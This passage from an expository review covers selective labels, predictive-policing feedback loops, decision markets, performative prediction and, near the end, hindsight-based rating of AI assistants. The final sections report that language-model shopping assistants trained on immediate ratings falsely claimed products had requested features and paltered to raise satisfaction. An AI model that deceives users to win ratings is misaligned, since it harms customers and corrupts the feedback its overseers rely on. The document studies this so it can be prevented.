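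This comparison requires judges who differ in leniency but hear similar cases. In New York, cases went largely to whichever judge was working that day, and defendants' average characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency. The comparison also assumes that, at each level of predicted risk, lenient and strict judges release people who are equally risky on average. For example, if lenient judges were unusually good at reading a defendant's demeanor, the people they released would be less risky than the model predicted, and the comparison would make the model look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for such a skill and report that it does not explain their results.

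Contraction can test only stricter rules, because it provides no outcomes for people whom even the lenient judges jailed. To estimate the effect of basing all release decisions on the model's ranking, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes using those of released defendants with similar records. They concluded that the model could cut failures by about 25% without jailing more people. This figure is less reliable because judges may have jailed some defendants for reasons missing from the data, but the results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about those reasons.

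Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out when differences between decision-makers are enough to recover the missing outcomes exactly. Suppose a lender randomly assigns similar applicants to two loan officers. The strict officer approves 50% of applicants, and 45% of applicants both get a loan and repay it. The lenient officer approves 70%, and 60% get a loan and repay it. With two officers, the formula divides the difference in repaid loans by the difference in approvals:

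repayment rate = (0.60 − 0.45) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 75%.

If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, 75% is the repayment rate of the extra applicants the lenient officer approves. Treating it as the rate for all applicants requires assuming that the officers' disagreements are unrelated to hidden differences in people's chance of repaying. In this example, the assumption implies that half of the applicants the lenient officer rejects would have repaid, which nobody has observed. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many uses and also derive ranges that do not need it. The records alone place the overall rate between 60%, if none of the lenient officer's rejected applicants would repay, and 90%, if all of them would.

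*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses agreement among experts instead. If several experts would consistently reject a case, the method can add it to the training data as a failure. This is reasonable when the experts know something missing from the data. But if every lender wrongly puts the first group's repayment rate at 50%, the method would record good borrowers as defaulters.

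### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police patrols discover crime only where they go, and some departments use past incidents to decide where to patrol next. In PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, each crime temporarily raises the predicted chance of more in the same area, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn containing balls of two colors, one for each region. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the region of that color and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color. The mix of balls is therefore both the crime record and the patrol plan. The goal is for each region's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

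If the two regions have identical crime rates and start with one ball each, every long-run split is equally likely. The department may end up sending 90% of its patrols to one region because of a few early discoveries.

Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in region A and an 11% chance in region B. B should get about 52% of patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them. If B already has 90% of patrols, it produces 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099 discoveries a day, compared with 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 in A. B therefore supplies 90.8% of new records, which raises its share of patrols further, and its share rises at every other split too. This happens because the urn is updated with total discoveries, without adjusting for the number of patrols. A department that divided discoveries by patrols would find 11 crimes per 100 patrols in B and 10 in A, as long as it kept visiting both.

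The runaway can be very slow when crime rates are this close. With one ball each at the start and chance ignored, B's share reaches about 64% after 1,000 discoveries, but 90% only after tens of billions. Over any realistic period, early luck could matter more than the one-point difference in crime.

Larger differences between regions have faster effects. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and set each region's starting number of balls to its past incident count. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. When the simulation compared the two regions with the most past incidents, the region with more incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved toward 100%.

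Crimes reported by residents reduce the error because the reports come in regardless of where police patrol. When reported and discovered crimes had equal weight, the urn still settled on the wrong split, but the paper's formula puts the first region's share at about 60%, much closer to the correct 56.7%. This calculation assumes that residents report crime accurately everywhere and that patrols do not affect how much they report.

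Ensign and colleagues correct the rest of the error by discarding some discoveries. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and keeps the record only if its color differs from the first. With 90% of patrols in B, the department keeps one in ten of B's discoveries and nine in ten of A's. It therefore records an average of 0.0099 discoveries a day from B and 0.0090 from A, which matches the true ratio of 11 to 10.

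In simulations, the corrected urn converged on the right split. The researchers also filtered PredPol's inputs the same way, without changing the software, and simulated 300 years. The forecasts, which had varied widely from run to run without the filter, now stayed around the correct split but were still noisy.

The correction depends on patrols discovering crime at its true rate in both regions. If officers in one region stop more people and record a larger share of its offenses, the corrected system will learn an inflated crime rate for that region. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work in that case.

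### Approving a few rejected cases at random

When patrols are split 90–10 between two regions, the correction discards about 83% of discoveries. The department could instead keep every record and weight it by one divided by the probability of the patrol that produced it. A discovery in the region with 10% of patrols would count ten times, and one in the region with 90% would count about 1.1 times. This is inverse-probability weighting, which statisticians have used in surveys since the 1950s.

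A lender can use the same weights to learn about the applicants it rejects if it approves a few of them at random. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 rejected applicants a 2% chance of a loan. It then sees about 20 outcomes and weights each by 50, so that together they represent all 1,000. If 16 of 20 borrowers repay, the estimated repayment rate is 80%.

With 20 outcomes and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. A higher approval rate makes the estimate more precise but leads to more defaults:

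| Random approval rate | Outcomes | Weight of each | Standard error | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 13 points | 2 |
| 2% | 20 | 50 | 9 points | 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 6 points | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 4 points | 20 |

These standard errors assume that the lender divides by the number of loans it made. If it approves each applicant independently and always divides by 1,000, chance variation in the number of loans raises the standard error at a 2% approval rate to about 20 points.

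Twenty loan outcomes would be enough for the group in the first example to qualify for ordinary lending. If the lender again gives its mistaken estimate of 50% the weight of ten loans, 16 repayments out of 20 raise the estimate to 70%, which is above the cutoff.

The lender has to choose at random and record the probability of each approval. If staff pick the most promising rejected applicants, the outcomes will be too good to represent the rest. The method also fails for applicants with no chance of approval, because they have no recorded outcomes to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains exact results only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of being observed, and that approval is unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the recorded features.

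Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lending in which loan decisions also changed applicants' credit scores. A method that combines such weights with predictions of missing outcomes became extremely inaccurate, probably because the lender used a firm cutoff. Their own method came closest to the results of a lender that knew every applicant's outcome. It uses similar approved applicants to calculate a range of possible repayment rates for each rejected applicant, then trains for the worst case. But the lender must know how quickly repayment rates change as applicants become less similar, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. The main experiments gave the lender this information, while a supplementary test estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants.

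Approving applicants at random costs a lender the most when it knows the least about who will repay, but that is also when random approvals are most informative. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) analyzes a decision-maker who treats all applicants alike and weighs the cost of learning against later gains. The best policy is to start with a lenient cutoff and make it stricter as outcomes accumulate. According to *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), a decision-maker who discounts later gains may eventually stop accepting applicants, while one who cares only about the long-run average should always keep some chance of acceptance.

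Mistakenly releasing a defendant can do more harm than making a bad loan, because someone may be killed. In the New York study, among the released defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, 56.3% missed a court date and 4.8% were rearrested for murder, rape or robbery. If a court randomly released 20 people with that level of risk, it should expect about one arrest for those crimes. Defendants whom judges chose to jail might be even more dangerous. The court could limit random release to cases close to the cutoff, but it would then learn nothing about the rest.

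Where random approval is too dangerous, researchers can instead randomize which cases come with AI advice, while a person still makes every decision. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that does this. Researchers can use it to measure exactly how much the advice changes the quality of decisions, even though many outcomes remain unseen. The method gives only a range for how the AI system would perform alone, because the system might approve people whom the human decision-makers rejected. The range grows with the number of such cases, but combining outcomes from the cases with and without advice makes it narrower than using only the group with the higher approval rate.

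### Honest forecasts for options nobody chooses

Random choice also affects whether forecasters have a reason to be honest. In a decision market, traders forecast how well each option would turn out, and the organizer uses the forecasts to choose one. The organizer can score only the forecasts for the chosen option, so a trader may gain by influencing the choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always picking the option with the best forecast does not reliably reward honesty, whatever scoring rule the organizer uses.

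For example, suppose the market gives project A an 80% chance of success and project B a 50% chance. A trader agrees about A but believes that B's chance is 75%. The organizer pays traders according to how much they reduce the squared error of the chosen project's forecast. If the trader honestly moves B to 75%, the organizer picks A and pays the trader nothing, because the trader didn't change A's forecast. If the trader moves B to 81%, the organizer picks B, and the trader's expected payment is 0.25² − 0.06² = 0.059. The trader therefore profits by lying, and the organizer chooses the worse project.

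Now suppose the organizer picks the favorite 99% of the time and the other project 1% of the time, and divides each payment by the probability of its choice. An honest trader has a 1% chance of a payment 100 times as large, so the expected payment is 0.25², or about 0.063. A trader who lies still has an expected payment of 0.059. Dividing by the probability cancels the trader's influence over the choice, just as inverse-probability weights cancel a lender's influence over which outcomes it sees.

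*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper for a given way of choosing if an honest report has a higher expected score than any other report. Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a decision market is strictly proper if and only if the organizer chooses at random, with some chance of choosing each option.

The organizer must therefore sometimes choose an option that looks worse, and the less likely that choice is, the larger the payment when it happens. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the organizer to large losses. It proposes that traders forecast a proxy instead, so that the organizer can choose without randomness. Traders would then have a reason to forecast the proxy well, but the quality of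 the decision would depend on how closely the proxy tracks the real outcome.

The theorem also assumes that traders can see the market's forecasts and work out how their own will affect the choice. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a system for judging borrowers in which people report at the same time, without seeing each other's reports. They therefore can't be sure which borrowers will get loans, and under certain conditions this uncertainty makes honesty the best strategy even if the final choice involves no randomness. A lender using this system could get honest forecasts about every applicant, but it would still not learn whether the rejected ones would have repaid.

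## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

A lender that approved everyone would see every outcome, but its predictions could still affect those outcomes. If a bank rates a borrower as risky and charges a higher interest rate, the larger payments make default more likely. The bank's records then seem to confirm a forecast that the bank helped make true. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative, and study what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that the model has influenced.

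### Applicants who respond to the score

Their main experiment simulates a bank that scores loan applicants. The applicants are 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. The bank's model, a logistic regression, multiplies each of ten features by a weight and converts the total into a probability of default. Applicants know the weights and can change three features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. The simulation penalizes large changes disproportionately more than small ones.

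An applicant who balances this cost against a better score changes each of the three features from x to

x′ = x − εθ

where θ is the feature's weight and ε is larger when changes are cheaper. If credit use has a weight of 0.5 and ε is 1, every applicant reduces it by half a standard deviation. This doesn't affect anyone's chance of defaulting, so the applicants are only gaming the score. The bank retrains on the altered features and publishes new weights, and the applicants respond to those.

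### Stability and optimality

Now let θ stand for all of a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that result from deploying it, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or error, on a data point z. Performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk:

θ_PO = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

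A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A model is optimal if no other candidate would do better when each is evaluated on the data it would produce. A model is stable if no other candidate would do better on the data that this model produces, so retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back.

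Developers can check for stability by collecting new data and retraining. A 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also titled *Performative Prediction*, compares stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. Optimality is harder to check because data collected under one model generally don't show what would happen under another. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes how some researchers therefore look for stable models as a substitute for optimal ones.

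### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change. The researchers measure this movement by the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the credit experiment, it is at most the ε in the applicants' formula times the change in the parameters.
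- The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is high, the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, so a small change in the data moves the best parameters only slightly.
- The smoothness constant, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. When β is low, a shift in the data has only a weak pull on the parameters.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If any one of the conditions on ε, β and γ fails, retraining may never settle.

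In the credit experiment, retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, a large ε made the weights swing back and forth.

The guarantee covers very little gaming. The researchers set γ to about 0.054 by penalizing large weights, and β was at least 2, so the theorem applies only when ε is below about 0.027. An applicant facing a weight of 1 would then change a feature by less than 3% of a standard deviation. Of the ε values tested, only 0.01 was low enough. Retraining can still converge outside the guaranteed range. A slower method, which adjusted the model by one small step per round, converged for small values of ε, though none of them met the condition that guarantees convergence for that method. The experiment used a formula in place of real applicants, so it doesn't show how sensitive actual credit data are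 to the model.

### The stable forecast can have the largest error

Forecasts can also change the outcomes themselves. Suppose an evaluator forecasts a probability q that a project will succeed, and a company assigns more staff to projects with higher forecasts. The resulting success rate is

p = 0.2 + 0.6q.

If the evaluator starts at q = 0.9, 74% of projects succeed. Retraining on those outcomes lowers the forecast to 0.74, which lowers the success rate to 64%. The next two forecasts are 0.64 and 0.59, and the sequence converges to 0.5, where half of the projects succeed. This convergence follows from the theorem, because squared error has γ = β = 2 and the sensitivity is 0.6, below the limit of 1.

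The expected squared error has two parts:

(p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The first is how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second is how unpredictable the outcome is. The outcome is most unpredictable when success and failure are equally likely.

| Forecast q | Success rate p | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
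| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The stable forecast is the only accurate one, yet it has the highest expected error. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are inaccurate but have lower expected errors because they make the outcome more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low, but in this example their upper bound on the distance is 1.2, and no two forecasts can be more than 1 apart.

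Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning fits the current data better, while steering changes the data to make them easier to predict. If the evaluator raises its forecast from 0.5 to 1, its error on the current outcomes rises from 0.25 to 0.50. Once the company responds to the new forecast, the error falls to 0.20, which is below the original 0.25 entirely because of steering.

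A forecast can be stable or optimal without leading to good outcomes. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same error, although one leads to 20% of projects succeeding and the other to 80%. The stable forecast leads to 50% only because the company's response and the retraining balance there.

Ordinary retraining treats recorded outcomes as fixed, so it leads to a forecast of 0.5. But if developers deployed several evaluators and kept the one with the lowest error in live use, they would favor forecasts near 0 or 1. This common way of choosing between models can therefore reward steering even if nobody intends it.

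### Self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it leads to the outcome it describes. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that at least one such forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. There may be several.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts the chance of a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. If the newspaper publishes a probability q, the actual probability becomes

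q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. Repeated retraining leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. The same bank could be fairly safe or close to collapse depending on the newspaper's first forecast.

The usual proper scoring rules, including squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models, are guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. In the bank run example, squared error rewards the worst forecast. An accurate forecast of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09, while a forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and so has an expected squared error of only 0.054.

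*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and it proposed a class of rules that avoids this in a simple model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues examined the problem more generally. They found that, for every strictly proper rule, outcome probabilities can depend on the forecast in such a way that only one forecast is self-fulfilling and another gets a better expected score. If the function from forecasts to outcome probabilities is smooth and chosen at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

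The size of the error depends partly on the number of outcomes. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a suitable rule can make the error as small as the designer wants, but it penalizes errors much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the forecast of project success within one percentage point of the truth, the rule in their proof would penalize errors near a probability of 2/3 about 150 times as heavily as equal errors near 1/2. They prove that any rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. If there are several self-fulfilling forecasts, the rule still favors the highest or the lowest of them.

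With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random responses, the average error under squared-error scoring was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The simulated responses were linear, so this figure is only a rough guide to real forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training the forecaster to fit outcomes that are held fixed during each update, as in ordinary retraining. The forecaster then has no incentive to steer the outcomes. Under suitable conditions it reaches a self-fulfilling forecast, but which one it reaches depends on its starting point and other arbitrary details of training.

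### Forecasting each possible response

Some forecasts can't be accurate because people act on them. A forecast of many Covid-19 cases is wrong if it leads to social distancing that prevents them, and a forecast of few cases is wrong if it leads to no distancing and the virus spreads. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, recommend forecasting the number of cases both with and without distancing. Both forecasts can then be accurate, as long as they affect cases only through the choice of policy.

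Conditional forecasts, such as those in a decision market, still give forecasters an incentive to influence the choice. If a company is choosing between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 25% chance, a forecaster can get it to pick B by claiming that A has only a 20% chance. B's outcome is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

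Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the outcome's unpredictability from the error. In the staffing example, only the inaccuracy column of the table would then count, so 0.5 would score best. Estimating the unpredictability requires at least two outcomes for the same forecast. The method rewards accuracy but not good outcomes, so in the bank example an accurate forecast of a 90% risk would score as well as an accurate one of 10%.

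They also show that a different payment can reward both accuracy and good choices when the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. The forecaster receives a share of the decision-maker's gain, plus an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse option attractive. But if the recorded gain differs from the true goal, the forecaster has a reason to favor options that only look good in the records.

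### Low regret leads to stability

The convergence theorem requires the data to respond smoothly to the forecast, but many institutions act only when a forecast crosses a cutoff. Suppose a school gives extra help to a group of students if it forecasts that 50% or fewer will graduate. In the extreme case, everyone graduates with help and nobody does without it. A forecast of 0% then leads to a graduation rate of 100%. Retraining on that result gives a forecast of 100%, so the school withdraws the help and nobody graduates. If the school keeps retraining on only the latest results, the forecast will alternate between 0% and 100% forever and be off by 100 percentage points every time.

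Retraining on all past results is much more stable. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, with the swings gradually dying out. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that this is part of a general pattern. It uses regret, which is the total loss of the models a learner deployed minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Gradient descent has this property for convex losses if its step sizes are chosen well.

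Suppose a developer takes all the models from T rounds of no-regret learning and picks one at random for each new case. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is approximately stable, meaning that on the data the mixture produces, no single model's expected loss is lower than the mixture's by more than the total regret divided by T. The proof works because each round's data come from the model deployed in that round, so losses on the recorded data match expected losses on average, both for the deployed models and for any alternative.

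The result needs no assumption about how people respond to the models. Earlier theorems assumed that models have limited influence. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same two researchers, calls that assumption "patently false in practice." The result depends on choosing randomly between models, because a single stable model may not exist, as in the school example, and can be very hard to compute even when it does.

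The result still guarantees only stability. A no-regret learner does about as well as the best fixed model on the data that its own models produced, but this comparison does not show whether a different model would have produced much better data. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work showing that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk, as in the staffing example.

### What retraining converges to

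In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (July 2026), Hardt asks what information remains after many rounds of retraining. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions. Recorded watch time then depends partly on the video's quality, which he calls the stable signal, and partly on the prediction.

Suppose a video's recorded watch time is a weighted average of its quality (10%) and the platform's prediction (90%). The video's quality is worth 10 minutes, but the platform starts by predicting 0. The recorded time is 1 minute, which becomes the next prediction. The following predictions are 1.9 and 2.7 minutes, and after 22 rounds the prediction is about 9 minutes. Each round keeps 90% of the previous error, so retraining eventually recovers the quality even though the prediction has nine times as much influence as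 quality on the recorded time.

If the prediction counts for 200% instead of 90%, predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With a penalty that cuts each new prediction to a third of the recorded time, the prediction for the 10-minute video converges to 1 minute. The penalty shrinks the predictions for all videos by the same factor, so they are too low but still rank the videos correctly.

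The ranking can be wrong if videos respond differently to promotion. Suppose quality again has a weight of 10%. Video A has a quality of 10 minutes and a feedback weight of 0.5, so its prediction converges to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 minutes. Video B has a quality of 8 minutes and a feedback weight of 0.8, so its prediction converges to 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 minutes. The platform would permanently rank the worse video higher. Hardt's equations allow for such differences, and he notes that the limit may then not even have the same direction as the stable signal.

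When the feedback is uniform and constant, developers can estimate its strength from three successive models. In the staffing example, the forecast falls from 0.9 to 0.74 and then to 0.644. The second drop (0.096) is 0.6 times the first (0.16), so the feedback strength is 0.6. Developers can use this to calculate the stable forecast of 0.5 without further retraining.

Hardt also applies the theory to language models trained partly on text written by earlier models, where human-written text is the stable signal. If each new training set is 10% human text and 90% text from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by 10% per round, reaching about a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. The share of human text can even decline, as long as it doesn't do so too fast.

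Keeping all the old data makes convergence much slower. If developers add new text to a growing pool in the same proportions, 10% human and 90% model, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1) after t rounds. Reducing the gap to a tenth of its original size would take on the order of 10 billion rounds, compared with roughly a hundred if the new text were half human and half model.

These results are proofs that assume perfect training on unlimited data. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output stays the same. But Hardt acknowledges that in practice, earlier studies found that repeated training on generated text can make a model degenerate. The theory therefore explains why some human text helps, but not how much a real model needs.

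### When the policy searches for errors

In the credit experiment, ε increased as applicants' features became easier to change. For a policy trained against an evaluator, the equivalent is more optimization, from longer training or a weaker KL penalty.

Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to write a plain answer, which scores 0.70, and a padded one, which scores 0.69. Retraining the evaluator raises the padded answer's score to 0.71. If the KL penalty has weight τ, the fully trained policy's odds of writing the padded answer are e^(d/τ), where d is the padded answer's score minus the plain one's. With τ = 0.1, the probability of padding rises from 47.5% to 52.5%. With τ = 0.001, it rises from less than 0.01% to more than 99.99%. A tiny change in the evaluator can therefore replace nearly all the data when the penalty is weak, much like crossing the school's cutoff. The next retraining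 may lower the padded answer's score again and return the policy to plain answers.

The theorem's strong convexity requirement also fails for neural networks, which make up most modern evaluators. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by requiring the data to respond smoothly to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. But their condition also requires every deployed model to produce the same range of cases, with limited differences in how often each occurs. Hardt likewise assumes a fixed range of cases. A policy that discovers a new kind of answer, or stops producing an old one, violates both assumptions.

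Optimization also shifts the data toward cases the evaluator misjudges, as in the gold-model experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern with small language-model judges, though the decline in gold scores was milder when the judges reasoned before scoring.

Farina and Perdomo's theorem applies more widely. One version covers data that depend on every model deployed so far, so it allows for a policy that keeps what it learned by exploiting old evaluators. But it assumes that the evaluator's developers can keep regret low, which is hard to guarantee for a large neural network. Retraining in rounds narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has tested whether evaluators retrained this way meet the conditions of any of these theorems.

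Even a stable evaluator, one that retraining no longer changes, can keep a serious error. Suppose it underrates short answers, and a policy trained against it stops writing them. The evaluator may then predict the outcomes of the remaining long answers perfectly, so retraining on them doesn't correct its error about short answers. A lender's mistaken rejections can persist for the same reason, because the lender never sees whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

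## Raters who see the outcome before they judge

People who rate an assistant's advice right after a conversation have to predict how well the advice will turn out. The assistant supplies much of the information they use, so it can raise its rating by making the outcome sound better than it will be. Raters who see the outcome first don't need to predict it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this remedy in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). In their method, a language model simulates what happens after a conversation, and the rater sees the result before judging the advice.

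### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as the sum of the rewards over the N steps after the conversation, with a discount factor γ. Each reward depends on the state of the world, the user's action and the user's preferences. The expected utility depends on whose beliefs about the world go into the calculation:

- The foresight value is the utility expected under the user's beliefs at the end of the conversation.
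- The hindsight value is the utility expected under the simulator's beliefs, which must not depend on what the assistant said.

In both cases the user acts on the assistant's advice, so the advice can change the hindsight value only by changing what the user does. Praising a bad product may persuade the user to buy it, but does not improve the simulated result of buying it.

This protection fails if the simulator's prompt includes the conversation. Suppose the assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution. The simulator might then describe the customer enjoying an 8K picture, and the rater would reward the false claim. Developers can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt. The simulator may still be wrong about the television, but the assistant's claims can't make that error worse.

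### A television with the wrong resolution

In the main experiment, a customer consults a shopping assistant about three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. The assistant sees the full list of features, although some entries are marked as unspecified. The customer doesn't see the list and has to ask. Prices are visible in some scenarios and hidden in others.

The customer needs one particular feature, and the purchase determines the utility:

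- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying an item without the feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

In one scenario, the customer needed 8K resolution, but all three televisions had only 4K. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two of them had 8K, and the customer chose the cheaper of those, at $1,021. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings said that none did, and the customer bought nothing.

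| Advice | Purchase | Utility the customer expects | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: two have 8K | The $1,021 television | 1 | −1 |
| True: none has 8K | None | 0 | 0 |

If raters compared the two conversations according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these utilities as scores, they would prefer the false advice 73% of the time right after the conversations, but only 27% of the time once they knew the television's real resolution. The same pair of conversations would therefore train the assistant to lie under the first rating scheme and to tell the truth under the second.

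### Satisfaction and utility in training

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two of Meta's open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and did the rating. It talked to the assistants of two imaginary stores, decided at each whether to buy, and chose the store with the better service. For each assistant, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these choices for training and 1,000 for validation, then tested the trained assistant on another 1,200 scenarios.

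They trained with two algorithms, DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that they used with a separate reward model. Under partial hindsight, the rater saw limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item had the required feature. Under full hindsight, the rater saw all the outcome information. The first version of the paper, *RLHS* (2025), gives these results, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

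| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction, DPO | Utility, DPO | Satisfaction, PPO | Utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, because that outcome scores −1 and all others score 0 or more. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together. Satisfaction ended much lower than with immediate ratings, but an honest assistant has to disappoint customers when no option suits them. A company that chose an assistant by satisfaction alone would have picked the one that misled the most customers.

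Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an assistant that recommended restaurants and another that advised on online courses. Customers needed a specific feature, such as a vegan menu or a certificate, but again could not see which options had it. Training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while training on hindsight ratings improved utility.

### Two hundred human shoppers

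Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. One version was trained on immediate ratings and the other on partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used each version. Participants questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could return it. Finally, everyone rated the service again.

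| Assistant trained on | First rating | Second rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received almost equal first ratings, although one was much worse. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. That assistant's rate of false statements across the ten scenarios was 80%, compared with 0% for the other.

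The study used only ten scenarios, and the assistants' answers were written in advance, so everyone with the same assistant and scenario chose from the same replies. The significance tests treat all participants as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Still, the differences are large and agree with the simulations.

### Effects on truthfulness elsewhere

In a companion study, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how training on immediate ratings had changed the assistants' claims. When the requested feature was missing, Llama-3-8B claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the list did not specify the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same products suggested that its beliefs about them had changed little, but its claims no longer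 followed those beliefs closely.

The study also measured paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Before training, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in utility. After training, the loss was 0.89, the largest of the four kinds of misleading language studied. A rater who only checks facts could approve such an answer, but seeing that the customer bought the wrong product gives the rater a reason to mark it down.

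Training on shopping conversations also affected unrelated tests. HaluEval asks a model to recognize made-up content:

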